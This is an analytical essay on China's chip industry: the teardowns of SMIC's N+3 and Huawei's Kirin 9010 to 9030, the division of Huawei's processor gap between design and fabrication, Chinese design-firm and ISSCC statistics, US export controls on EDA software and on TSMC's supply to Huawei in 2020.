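In *Kirin 9010*, the blogger tphuang reports that the chip's big core did 25% more integer work and 20% more floating-point work per clock than the 9000S's. The clock was 12% slower, so the net integer gain was about 10% (1.25 × 0.88 = 1.10). That fits the single-digit gains that *Huawei's new Kirin 9010 brings minor CPU improvements* reports from early Geekbench results.

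Huawei achieved the gain by making the core wider. The decoder, which translates instructions into the core's internal operations, could handle eight instructions per cycle instead of six. The number of integer arithmetic units rose from four to six, and most of the queues that hold waiting instructions grew. The core also mispredicted which way a program would branch 3.19% of the time, down from 3.55%, compared with 2.44% for an iPhone.

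The whole chip grew by about 11%, presumably in part because of the larger core, while the graphics unit stayed the same. tphuang is enthusiastic about Chinese chips and gives little detail about the tests, but going from six to eight decoders is a real design change, and a per-clock gain of about this size is plausible.

The 9020 followed in late 2024. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* describes it as an incremental improvement with a rearranged floorplan, still on N+2. When rumours of a 5 nm chip turned out to be false, Fortune (2024) put Huawei about five years behind TSMC. In 2025, people also believed SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin X90 laptop chip on a 5 nm process, until TechInsights opened one and found N+2 again (LaPedus, *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*).

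Huawei therefore spent more than two years on one process. It kept changing the cores during that time, and their part numbers differ between the 9000S, 9010 and 9020, according to a list at jia.je. But it also relied on bigger chips, and the 9020 is 28% larger than the 9000S. A designer stuck on one process can keep adding area for a while, but gets fewer chips from each wafer.

### What SemiAnalysis found in N+3

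SMIC's next process, N+3, reached the market in the Kirin 9030 at the end of 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls it a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class process, but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance more favorably, as approaching the 5 nm class, but gave no numbers.

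Ahmad and Wagner published figures in June 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells chip teardowns, and their article also advertises the company's new laboratory and criticizes its main competitor, TechInsights. Both companies agree that N+3 belongs to the 7 nm class, which makes that classification more credible.

The SemiAnalysis team cut thin slices through the Kirin 9030 and examined them with an electron microscope. Slices in one direction show the transistor fins and half of the wiring layers, and slices at right angles show the gates and the other half. They did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. TSMC can use EUV machines for N6, but SMIC can't for N+3, so comparing the chips shows what SMIC has to do differently to reach a similar density.

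Ahmad and Wagner calculated density from the sizes of two common standard cells, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a storage element at 40%. They got 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. The gates are 57 nm apart in both processes, so SMIC's lead comes entirely from cell height, which is 228 nm in N+3 and 240 nm in N6, a difference of 5%.

SMIC gets shorter cells partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly over the working part of the transistor rather than off to the side. TSMC doesn't do this in N6. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their measurements of the smallest features come from a few cuts, so "about as dense as N6" is a safer conclusion than "denser than N6". N+3 is about 18% less dense than N5, the process Huawei had in 2020.

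The most widely repeated number from the teardown is 32.5 nm, the distance between neighbouring wires in N+3's lowest metal layer. The same distance is about 40 nm in N6 and 36 nm in Intel's newest processors, which use its 18A process. Intel has less need to pack its signal wires tightly because it delivers power from the back of the chip, leaving more room for them on the front. SMIC's smaller distance therefore doesn't show that it has overtaken Intel.

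One round of the ridge-and-film method described earlier can't make wires with 32.5 nm spacing using DUV light, so SMIC has to run two rounds, known as quadruple patterning. The wires alternate between slightly different widths, from 21.5 to 24 nm, which is what two rounds would produce. TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning for its wires. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" from SMIC's tighter patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*.

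Ahmad and Wagner also found only one standard-cell library in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. TSMC offers two libraries for N6, a compact one with two fins and a faster one with three. Designers normally use the faster cells on the few signal paths that limit clock speed and the compact cells everywhere else. In the Kirin 9030, the fastest and slowest cores use cells with the same height and number of fins.

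The apparent lack of a three-fin cell library could explain part of Huawei's low clock speeds, though the team may have missed one. They looked for it in the graphics unit, but their cut landed in the memory beside it. They think the library is missing because SMIC has few customers and Chinese design software is limited. If they're right, the gap is hard to classify as either a design or a fabrication problem, since SMIC's machines could presumably print a three-fin cell if someone developed it.

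### What Huawei did with the denser process

The Kirin 9030 is about the same size as the 9020, and Ahmad and Wagner call it a refresh of the old design. By the rough estimate above, it was the first Chinese-made Kirin with as many transistors as the Kirin 9000 had five years earlier, but it took a chip a third larger to fit them.

The fastest core shrank by 21%, excluding its private cache. Huawei then doubled that cache and raised the clock by 10%, to 2.75 GHz. It used the rest of the space for a fourth middle core, larger shared caches, an extra AI core and six graphics units instead of four.

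Graphics improved most, by 70% and 79% in two 3DMark tests. A 50% increase in graphics units and an 11% higher clock would together give about 67%, so most of the gain came from the extra units. The 9030 was slightly faster than Apple's 2022 A16 in one of these tests, but Qualcomm's current flagship was 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the 9030, depending on the test.

The smaller processor cores improved through design as well as process. The middle cores did 17% more integer work per clock cycle than the 9020's, and the smallest cores did 14% more. But the middle cores' integer efficiency fell by 7% because their power consumption rose faster than their speed, and neither type could hold its rated maximum clock speed. Notebookcheck found that the 9030 Pro in the Mate X7, a thin folding phone, was hardly faster than the 9020, perhaps because the phone couldn't get rid of the heat.

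### Splitting the gap in processor speed

Ahmad and Wagner's figures can be used to divide Huawei's deficit in single-core speed between work per clock and clock frequency. Speed is the product of the two, so logarithms are a natural way to compare their contributions. The M1 is 1.57 times as fast as the 9030's fastest core and does 1.35 times as much work per clock, so work per clock accounts for ln 1.35 / ln 1.57, or about two thirds, of the M1's lead.

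| Core | Speed (Kirin 9030 = 1) | Work per clock | Clock frequency | Per-clock share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 (2020, TSMC N5) | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 67% |
| Arm C1 Ultra (2025) | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.38 | 54% |
| Apple M5 (2025) | 2.7 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 47% |

If work per clock depended only on design, design would explain most of Huawei's gap with the M1 and about half of its gap with the newest cores. That would be strong evidence against the view that Huawei's lag is all in fabrication.

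The per-clock figures are less certain than they look, though. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2017 Rate*, a collection of one enthusiast's processor tests, includes the M1 and the Kirin X90, which has the same core part number as the 9010. On a recent version of the Debian operating system, the M1 scored 7.97 at 3.2 GHz and the X90 scored 5.12 at 2.3 GHz, so the M1 led by only 12% per clock. On the previous version, the lead was 39%, because the X90 scored much lower and the M1 scored almost the same.

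The X90 ran in a virtual machine, which may have affected the result. Per-clock performance accounts for a quarter of the gap with the M1 in one comparison and half in the other, against two thirds in Ahmad and Wagner's. All three comparisons put Apple's 2020 core ahead of Huawei's per clock, but by very different margins.

### Why work per clock is not pure design

Apple's wider core benefits from a denser process, since TSMC's N5 fits about 22% more transistors into the same area than N+3. According to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb among chip architects, a core's performance grows with the square root of its size, so a core with 22% more transistors would be about 10% faster per clock. Factoring that out of the M1's 35% per-clock lead leaves about 22% for design, which is a little under half of the total gap in speed.

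Apple's M1 core and the Kirin core both draw about 4.5 W, although the M1 does more work per cycle and runs more cycles per second. A core that switches more transistors per cycle normally needs more power, unless each transistor runs at a lower voltage. N5 allows lower voltages, so some of the benefit of the better process appears as more work per cycle. Clever design can also save power, and the test results don't separate the effects of process and design.

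Design choices can also be mistaken for differences in fabrication, because designers choose the clock frequency. When Huawei widened its core for the 9010, the M1's clock advantage over Huawei's fastest core rose from 22% to 39%, even though SMIC was still using the same process. Judging fabrication by clock frequency would have wrongly suggested that SMIC had got worse. AMD's Ryzen 7 5700X, which TSMC makes on a 7 nm process, ran at 4.65 GHz in the jia.je tests, but it's a desktop chip that can use far more power, and it does less work per clock cycle than the X90.

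Together, the corrections suggest that design and fabrication each account for roughly half of Huawei's deficit in single-core speed. This estimate is loose, and either share could plausibly be a third or two thirds.

The gap is widest in efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core delivers 20% more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 W instead of 4.5 W, making it more than five times as efficient. TSMC has usually advertised power savings of around 30% per full node at the same speed, so the two steps from the 7 nm class to the 3 nm class would roughly halve the power. That leaves a factor of more than two that the manufacturing process doesn't explain. Some of it must come from Apple's design, and some from comparing a core running at its limit with one designed for low power.

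### Did losing TSMC hold back Huawei's core design?

Huawei's processor cores now trail in design as well as in process, which qualifies the claim that Chinese design was near the frontier. The 9030's fastest core roughly matches Arm's Cortex-X2 in performance per clock, which Ahmad and Wagner call "a genuine design achievement", but the X2 came out four years earlier.

This doesn't mean that Huawei's designers got worse, because Huawei's per-clock deficit to Apple has probably not grown since 2020 and may have shrunk. The Kirin 9000's fastest core was an Arm Cortex-A77. Multiplying the published gains from the A77 to the X1 (24%), from the X1 to the X2 (about 10%) and from the X2 to Apple's M1 (35%) suggests that the M1 did about 80% more per clock than that core. The figures come from different tests, so the total could be well off. Apple's M5 leads the Kirin 9030 by 60% per clock.

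Apple's lead in clock speed over Huawei has grown from 2% in 2020, when the M1 ran at 3.2 GHz and the Kirin 9000 at 3.13 GHz, to 69% between the M5 and the Kirin 9030. Huawei's choice of wide, slow cores accounts for part of the gap, but a company with a better process would have had less reason to make that choice. Of all the changes in the Kirin series, this one looks most like an effect of losing TSMC.

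Huawei lost its foundry, and US rules also restricted its access to Arm's chip designs. The Register (2019) reports that Arm came under the rules because some of its designs originated in its offices in Austin, Texas. According to TechNode (2021), Arm sells licences for finished cores and architecture licences, which provide only specifications and a set of tests and require the buyer to design the core. Arm told reporters in 2021 that its new v9 architecture was not covered by the rules and that HiSilicon could license it, according to the South China Morning Post.

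The 9000S fits this pattern. Its big cores were Huawei's own, and its small ones were the A510, which Patel and colleagues say Arm designed in France and Cambridge. Slashdot's *Huawei's New SoC Features Processor Cores Designed In-House* quotes an Ars Technica report in which analysts and industry insiders said designing its own cores gave Huawei more flexibility under the export controls. This doesn't prove that Huawei asked for Arm's newer big cores and couldn't get them. Huawei had also started designing its own cores before it lost access to TSMC. Chips and Cheese's *Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture* examines an early one, in a server chip that TSMC made on its 7 nm process.

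Xiaomi licensed a family of Arm cores for its XRING O3, so it didn't have to design them itself. The fastest core in that family, the C1 Ultra, does 45% more work per clock than Huawei's best core. Part of Huawei's deficit in work per clock may therefore come from losing a supplier of designs, which would have hurt Huawei even if TSMC had kept making its chips.

Evidence from the first few years suggests that design skill does not erode without a leading foundry. In the newer jia.je tests, the X90's core does 83% more work per clock than the TaiShan core in Huawei's older Kunpeng 920. The gain is still about 45% with the X90's lower score from the older Debian version. Both chips are made on 7 nm-class processes, so a denser process explains little of the gain.

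Progress since then looks slower. In the spring of 2024, tphuang placed the 9010's big core about halfway between Arm's Cortex-X2 and X3. A year and a half later, Ahmad and Wagner put the 9030's big core at roughly the X2 level, even though the chip used the next process. Different tests could explain the apparent decline, but the main changes Ahmad and Wagner list for the new core are a bigger cache and a higher clock, so it probably didn't improve much. Huawei may have decided that phone buyers would benefit more from better graphics and an extra middle core. It may also be running out of improvements that fit within the available area and power.

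Physical design is the skill most at risk. An architect can simulate a wider core for any process, but the engineers who lay out a chip learn from the foundry's design rules and from finished chips. HiSilicon has sold no chip made on a process denser than N5, while Apple, Qualcomm and now Xiaomi have had chips made on TSMC's 3 nm generation. If Huawei regained access to TSMC tomorrow, its first 3 nm chip would probably be worse than if it had never lost access.

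## Counts of design strength and reliance on foreign design tools

Huawei and Xiaomi are two of the richest of China's roughly 4,300 chip design companies. The quality of the others' designs is harder to judge because hardly anyone cuts their chips open to study them. Analysts mostly count companies, sales and research papers instead. These counts cover the whole industry, which no teardown does, but they measure the amount of design work in China rather than its quality.

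### Companies and sales

*How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (August 2024), by the American think tank ITIF, counts 582 Chinese design companies in 2010 and 3,243 in 2022. TechNode's *China's chip design progress in 2025* (2025) puts the number at 3,901. China's semiconductor industry association expects about 4,324 for 2026, according to the Beijing Daily article *今年国产芯片销售额预计超1.58万亿元* (2026).

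Most of these companies are very small. In 2025, 3,375 of them had fewer than 100 employees, and more than half had sales below $1.4 million. At most about 500 of the companies could staff a modern phone processor project, which needs hundreds of engineers. The share of very small firms hasn't fallen since. According to 每日经济新闻's *中国半导体行业协会魏少军：八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业* (2026), Wei Shaojun, who heads the association's design branch, put it at 87% in June 2026 and said the industry had enough junior and mid-level engineers but too few top ones.

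The association counted 646 billion yuan in sales in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *Wei Shaojun*, and forecasts 1,583 billion yuan for 2026, 89% more than in 2025. Stewart Randall, the consultant who wrote the TechNode article, had doubted that sales would reach 1,000 billion yuan even by 2030.

Wei attributes the 89% jump to demand for AI, which has lifted chip sales everywhere, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese engineers have improved. In 2023 the association's total was $76.7 billion, or about 15% of a world chip market of $527 billion. The 2026 forecast is roughly $235 billion, again about 15% of the world industry, which the Taiwanese chip executive Nicky Lu recently put at $1.6 trillion, according to 中央社's *2027國際固態電路研討會 台灣10篇論文入選* (2026). On these rough figures, Chinese designers have grown with the market without taking a larger share of it.

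Even 15% is probably too high. According to American industry data cited by ITIF, all Chinese chip companies, including those with factories, had 7.2% of the world market in 2023. That is about $38 billion, half of what the Chinese association counted for design companies alone. The association must be including sales that the American data leave out, perhaps those between Chinese firms or within one company. ITIF itself puts China's share of world design revenue at 8% in 2022, with no Chinese company among the 25 largest designers.

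Revenue is also a poor measure of design skill because it depends on access to a foundry. By 2022, HiSilicon had few new chips to sell, although its engineers could still design them.

Randall reports that cheap and mid-range chips for telecoms and consumer electronics bring in two thirds of Chinese design revenue. Processors bring in about 7.7%, against a world average of 25%. In 2024 the industry's sales rose 11.9% while those of its ten largest companies fell 3.7%, according to CSIS's *Innovation Competition in Chip Design Between the U.S. and China*, so the growth came from smaller firms.

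In a talk reported by DIGITIMES, Wei said that 22 Chinese designers listed in Shanghai had an average gross margin of 46.9% in 2021, against 62% for American chip companies. The Chinese firms spent a larger share of their revenue on research, 25.5% against 17%, but had to sell at lower prices.

### Papers at the main circuit conference

China does much better on counts of research papers. The International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) is the leading conference on chip design, and its authors usually have to show measurements from a working chip. Authors from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau had 68 of the 234 papers in 2024. In 2026 they had 96, nearly 40%, according to *从“四连冠”看中国“芯”的攀登* (孙, 2026). For the February 2027 conference they have 124 of 279, or 44%, against 49 for the United States, 45 for South Korea and 12 for Japan.

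Taiwan, the home of TSMC and MediaTek, has only 10, so the number of papers clearly doesn't track industrial strength.

Part of China's lead comes from how many papers its researchers submit. They submitted 460 for 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *ISSCC 2027台灣10篇論文入選 NVIDIA高速LPU將引領風騷* (2026). That is about 45% of the 1,029 submissions, almost the same as their share of accepted papers. Chinese papers are therefore accepted at about the same rate as others, which is impressive at this volume but doesn't suggest that the typical Chinese paper is better.

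Yang and Wang (2024), in *Analysis of technical hotspots in ISSCC 2024 papers*, examined each of the 68 papers from 2024. Only one had a company as its lead institution. The University of Macau and Tsinghua University led 27. Fifteen covered power management (the circuits that convert and regulate voltage), and only two covered digital architectures and systems, the field closest to phone processors and AI chips. None of the four papers in a session on newly released processors was Chinese.

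Many of the chips in these papers use processes between 22 and 180 nm. Universities can afford these processes, which are often the right choice for a voltage converter or a sensor. One group built a link that carries 112 gigabits per second over a single wire on a 28 nm process, which takes skill. But designing a small analog circuit on an old process doesn't show whether a team can lay out and check a chip with 20 billion transistors.

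Companies have become more visible since then. Huawei alone has four papers at the 2027 conference, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). One describes a flagship phone chip split across bonded dies, a method Huawei calls LogicFolding. Another describes a stacked voltage regulator that saves 59 W in an AI processor system.

The memory maker CXMT also has a paper, on a memory cell with an upright transistor that saves space. Kim Bong-jin, a Korean professor, said that in blind review it was "virtually impossible to tell" CXMT's papers from those of Samsung or SK hynix (Moon, 2026, *China's CXMT to showcase next-gen DRAM research alongside SK hynix*).

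Engineers give the area of a memory cell as a multiple of F², where F is roughly the finest feature the factory can print. CXMT's new cell needs 4F² and the standard cell needs 6F², so with the same F, CXMT's would be a third smaller. But in the same article, a researcher at South Korea's National NanoFab Center estimated CXMT's cell at 888 nm² and the Korean companies' cells at 726 nm². Those areas imply that F is about 14.9 nm for CXMT and 11.0 nm for its rivals. CXMT's cell is 22% larger despite its more compact layout because its factory prints coarser features. Design and fabrication can't be fully separated here, since building an upright transistor also takes manufacturing skill.

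### Design beside fabrication and tools

ITIF combined such counts with interviews, company case studies and an expert roundtable. In its 2024 report, it estimated that China was about five years behind in making leading-edge logic chips, and cited one commentator who thought Chinese chipmaking tools might be five generations behind. It found a smaller gap in design, putting the design of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro within 18 to 24 months of competitors' phones.

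That last estimate now looks generous. It rested partly on early comments from SemiAnalysis, and later tests of the phone's chip were less favorable. For Xiaomi, which can use TSMC, 18 to 24 months would be too pessimistic.

ITIF was also too pessimistic about memory, where it thought Chinese companies had fallen behind. YMTC, which makes flash memory, has now ranked third in the world by volume for two quarters in a row, according to 이 (2026), in *中 YMTC, 낸드 출하량 2분기 연속 3위…매출은 5위 그쳐*. It ranks only fifth by revenue because it sells few of the expensive products for servers.

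No single measure covers every stage of chip making, but the available shares can be set beside the most advanced work at each stage.

| Stage | Chinese share | Most advanced Chinese work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 8% of world design revenue (2022) | Xiaomi's phone chips for TSMC's 3 nm generation |
| Fabrication | About half of world capacity for mature chips (2025) | SMIC's N+3, in the 7 nm class |
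| Chipmaking tools | 35% of the home market (2025) | A 28 nm lithography machine, announced in 2023 |
| Design software | 11.5% of the home market (2020) | Tools for parts of a 7 nm design |
| Packaging and testing | 38% of the world market (2023) | Behind at the leading edge |

The fabrication share and the newer share for tools come from CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, and the other shares come from ITIF.

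Design looks like one of China's weaker stages by share alone, but the order is reversed in the last column. China has half of the world's mature fabrication capacity but only 8% of design revenue. The toolmaker Naura ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026), while no Chinese designer made the top 25 in 2022. However, Chinese designers have worked with a 3 nm process, while Chinese factories are still in the 7 nm class without EUV.

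The split between design and fabrication extends beyond Huawei, but only at the frontier. Xiaomi, Biren and a fairly small number of other firms can design chips that no factory in China can make, or can make well. China has plenty of factories for the thousands of firms that design cheap chips for mature processes, but those firms lack products that sell at a good price.

Measured by market share, China is catching up fastest in chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers had 4% of their home market in 2019, an estimated 14% in 2023 and 35% in 2025. CSIS thinks the recent gains probably reflect equipment for mature chips, so they are weak evidence of progress at the 7 nm class. CSIS also mentions reports that a team of former ASML engineers built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen, partly from old ASML components.

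Comparable figures for materials are scarce. Investment in materials rose by 59.6% in 2025 across the mainland and Taiwan, according to 孙, but that figure measures only spending. Zhejiang province has set five-year targets for home-grown photoresists and specialty gases, which suggests that domestic supply isn't yet good enough.

Estimates differ on what share of its own chips China makes. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, would produce $33.6 billion of chips in 2025, equal to 18% of the country's $183 billion market. CSIS gives about 30%. The two probably value chips differently, since a foundry charges much less for a wafer than the finished chips sell for.

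### What Chinese designers import

Chinese designers who work at the frontier rely on foreign suppliers for design work as well as on foreign foundries. At the industry's annual exhibition in late 2025, most of the companies Randall spoke to about AI chips or graphics processors admitted to using TSMC or American EDA tools. Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens and Arm all had stands there.

The software is hard to replace because a digital design passes through a long chain of programs. A Chinese company can replace one program and still need an American one for the next step. The foundry also has to approve the final checking tools for its process, and it has little reason to approve one that few customers use.

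Chinese EDA companies had 6.2% of their home market in 2018 and 11.5% in 2020, and forecasters expected 14% by 2025. That is slow progress compared with that of Chinese companies in chipmaking tools. A factory can buy a Chinese etching machine and keep its foreign lithography machines, but a design team that switches one program has to make sure its files still work in all the others.

Arm is the other big foreign supplier, and if it had cut Xiaomi off, Xiaomi would have been without most of its phone chip. Arm hasn't given all Chinese customers the same access. In late 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server cores to Alibaba, because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

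Chinese companies can respond by designing their own cores, as Huawei did, or by turning to RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without a licence. ITIF cites an estimate that more than 100 significant Chinese companies and at least 100 start-ups were designing RISC-V chips in 2024, many for fairly mundane products. Randall reports that some have since moved to server chips, and attributes this partly to the restrictions on Arm. But RISC-V supplies only the instruction set, so companies still need a fast core design, which is what Xiaomi was buying.

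### The software cut-off of 2025

In 2025 the United States briefly widened its controls on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which tested how much the software matters. Since 2022 the rules had covered only software for designing the most advanced type of transistor. On 23 May 2025 the Commerce Department told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply EDA software to anyone in China, for any kind of chip. Synopsys received a similar letter dated 29 May, and Siemens was also covered.

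The licence requirement worked like a ban, though it wasn't formally one. Reuters reported that Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders. Customers could generally keep using software they had already installed, but without the usual updates and support.

The department withdrew the letters on 2 July, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare earths. The restriction lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. A team midway through a three-year phone chip project could wait that long without much harm.

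The companies most affected were probably those about to start new designs. When Synopsys reported weak sales of design blocks that September, its chief executive said the restrictions had disrupted design starts in China. A new project often needs new licences, new IP cores and a tool version that matches the foundry's latest design kit, and the order had stopped all three.

Shares in Chinese EDA companies jumped when the news broke, but chip designers don't seem to have adopted their software, at least not right away. Designers at the exhibition a few months later were still using American tools. A company with a chip to finish has little reason to switch to weaker software once the better software is back on sale, even if it now trusts the supplier less.

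### What the Chinese tools cover

Huawei announced in March 2023 that it had developed EDA tools for chips at 14 nm and above, and that it had replaced 78 foreign software and hardware products in three years. Five months later it was selling the Kirin 9000S, a 7 nm-class chip beyond the range of those tools. Huawei must have used other software for at least part of the design, either American tools it already had or tools of its own that it had not made public.

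Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, said in 2023 that it fully supported digital chips at 7 nm and analog chips at 5 nm. However, ITIF quotes an Empyrean prospectus in which the company admitted that it "could not yet cover the full digital circuit process on its own". Both statements can be true if Empyrean has some tools that work at 7 nm but not the full set needed to design a digital chip. Observers cited by ITIF expected Chinese tools to advance mainly at 14 nm and above in the medium term.

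Gaps in Chinese design software may already be making Huawei's chips somewhat slower, since SemiAnalysis thought limited Chinese software was one reason the Kirin 9030 uses a single cell library.

Chinese toolmakers are now working hard on stacked chips, in which several dies sit on top of one another. Designing these chips requires software that can plan heat, power and wiring across all the dies at once. In August 2026 the national EDA centre, a Nanjing industrial park and a Zhuhai toolmaker opened a joint centre for this work, according to 紫牛新闻's *2026集成电路设计创新会议暨应用展在南京江北新区盛大开幕* (2026). Its stated aim is to take stacked designs from technical proposals to mass production, so the tools are presumably not yet ready for mass production. Because the field is young, Chinese companies are less far behind in it than in ordinary digital design.

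### How much leverage the software gives

One reading of this evidence is that design software gives Washington a second point of leverage, separate from the factories. Three foreign companies supply most of the software, all three stopped selling within days, and the Chinese replacements leave gaps. The other reading is that installed software is very hard to take away, because engineers can keep using old versions and copying a program is far easier than copying a lithography machine.

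Huawei is the best evidence for the second reading. It lost access to new American design software years before the 2025 order and has since released four generations of phone chips on two SMIC processes. But Huawei is unusual because it could afford to write its own tools, which would be beyond the means of a start-up with 80 employees.

How quickly old design software becomes useless depends largely on the foundry. TSMC introduces a new process every two or three years, with new transistors and design rules that old software can't handle. SMIC's process has changed much less, so a designer limited to SMIC can keep using old software much longer than one who works with TSMC.

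This limits what a software ban would add. It would hurt companies like Xiaomi most, because they need the newest tools for TSMC's newest processes, but the United States could instead stop TSMC from making their chips. A ban would act slowly on designers that have already lost access to TSMC, and would mainly affect the smaller firms. It would matter more if SMIC moved to a new kind of transistor, because its customers would then need tools they have never had.

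A long ban would also cost the suppliers money. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys' revenue and 12% of Cadence's in 2024. Much of that spending would go to Empyrean and its Chinese rivals, which have struggled to win customers while the American tools were for sale.

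## How losing TSMC affected Huawei from 2020 to 2023

A chip designer can keep using old software for years, but it needs a foundry that will accept its orders to get new chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Huawei on 15 May 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company four months later. Huawei's consumer revenue halved in 2021, and the company had no new flagship phone chip until August 2023.

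### The rules of May and August 2020

The US added Huawei to its Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence, in May 2019. The licence requirement covered American goods anywhere in the world. It covered a foreign product only if the product contained more than a set share of controlled American content or met the conditions of the foreign direct product rule, which then applied to a narrow range of goods made with sensitive American technology. Kirin chips evidently met neither test, because TSMC went on making them for another year.

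The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the May 2020 rule in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). It widened the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates in two ways:

1. A chip design became subject to the regulations if Huawei produced it with certain American technology or software. BIS gave EDA software as an example.
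2. A finished chip became subject to them if Huawei had designed it and a foundry made it with equipment that was a product of certain American technology.

The provision on finished chips stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. It applied even if Huawei had designed the chips without American software, and it covered any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. BIS later explained that equipment used at any stage, from product engineering to quality assurance, counted as essential, so a foundry couldn't avoid the rule by replacing a few American machines.

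Both provisions applied only to Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy a phone chip that another foreign company had designed, even if TSMC made it on the same machines. Gizchina's *TSMC confirms that it has not received orders from Huawei* (2020) reports that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in July that the halt didn't include "standard products". He didn't explain the term, but people took it to mean chips that HiSilicon had not designed. Taiwan's MediaTek could presumably have sold Huawei such a chip, but an American company needed a licence to sell it a comparable one.

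The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the loophole on 17 August 2020 with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*. The revised rule covered chips from any plant with the specified American equipment, "no matter from whose design", if Huawei was buying them or they were going into something Huawei made or ordered. It also covered wafers, finished or unfinished, so Huawei couldn't take half-made chips to another factory. The law firm ArentFox Schiff read the change as covering a wide range of off-the-shelf products (*BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*).

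The condition on who designed a chip had also been hard to apply. Companies told BIS that several firms often contribute to one chip, and one asked BIS to exempt chips that Huawei had not wholly or primarily developed. BIS instead widened the rule by dropping the condition.

An industry association asked for an exemption for older processes such as 28, 65 and 130 nm. BIS refused, so the rule applied to simple radio chips as well as 5 nm processors. But it would review licence applications case by case if the items could support only telecoms equipment and devices below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. Other applications faced a presumption of denial.

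### Why TSMC stopped and HiSilicon carried on

The May rule covered HiSilicon's designs as well as its chips, but US officials had no practical way to stop an engineer in Shenzhen from designing a chip with software that was already installed. They could much more easily stop TSMC from making HiSilicon's chips, because TSMC needed American equipment to serve all its customers.

In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held in July, an analyst asked whether the company would consider building an advanced production line without American technology. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, answered that this would be "extremely difficult" and that TSMC wasn't working on it.

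Huawei was a large customer, but TSMC could afford to lose it. TSMC's annual report for 2020 lists an unnamed "Customer B" that brought in 14% of revenue in 2019 and 12% in 2020. This was probably Huawei, which China Economic Review ranked as TSMC's second-largest customer. Defying the rule would have put the other 86% or so of TSMC's business at risk.

Obeying the rule cost TSMC little. In July it expected its 2020 revenue to grow by more than 20% in dollars, even with the new restrictions, and by October it expected about 30%. In its *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), TSMC forecast revenue of $12.4 to 12.7 billion for the fourth quarter, the first without Huawei, up from $12.1 billion in the third. Other customers had taken the capacity Huawei left empty, so the restrictions were cheap to enforce, and Huawei couldn't simply have resumed its old place if the US government had lifted them.

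HiSilicon kept working. Ken Hu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in March 2021 that it was "operating quite stably", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Event on the 31st*. Hu had an interest in saying so, but Huawei's spending supports his claim. Huawei's 2021 annual report shows research and development spending of 142.7 billion yuan, or 22.4% of revenue, both the highest in ten years. Huawei also held 416 billion yuan (about $65 billion) in cash and short-term investments. Few chip designers could pay their engineers for three years without a leading foundry to make their chips.

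### The last four months of supply

The May rule had a grace period that let TSMC deliver chips it had started making before 15 May, as long as they shipped by 14 September. On 16 July, TSMC told analysts that it had taken no new orders from Huawei and started no new production for the company since 15 May, and that it didn't plan to ship wafers after the deadline. Caixin Global (2020) notes that Liu didn't say whether TSMC would apply for a licence to continue.

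The grace period lasted just over 17 weeks, about as long as it takes to fabricate wafers on an advanced process, so TSMC could finish most of the wafers already in its factory but could not start any more. The number of chips Huawei could still get from TSMC was therefore largely fixed on the day the rule took effect.

One company asked BIS to extend the deadline to 15 November to match a more realistic production cycle. BIS refused because it had consulted many producers about the length of the grace period and no other producer had asked for more time. The August rule was the first to cover chips designed by other companies, and it allowed only four weeks for these. A foundry had to have started making them before 17 August and shipped them by 14 September.

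Huawei seems to have bought heavily before the deadline. In July 2020, AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* mentioned widespread speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders ahead of the ban. This is consistent with TSMC's accounts, in which Customer B spent NT$152.9 billion in 2019 and NT$167.4 billion in 2020. If Customer B was Huawei in both years, it spent 9% more in 2020 even though deliveries stopped in mid-September, and its average monthly spending over the months with deliveries rose by about 55%, from NT$12.7 billion to NT$19.7 billion.

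This doesn't mean that Huawei got 55% more chips each month, because wafers made on the new 5 nm process cost more than older ones. Some of the spending also went on chips that Huawei used straight away. But Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year when the May rule came, and could see that tighter restrictions might follow. A designer without that warning would have had less in stock.

### How many Kirin 9000s did Huawei have?

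Huawei launched the Kirin 9000 on 22 October 2020, more than five weeks after TSMC's last deliveries. At the time, Frumusanu mentioned speculation that Huawei had received only 3 to 5 million of the chips. Huawei refused to comment, and the origin of the figure is unclear.

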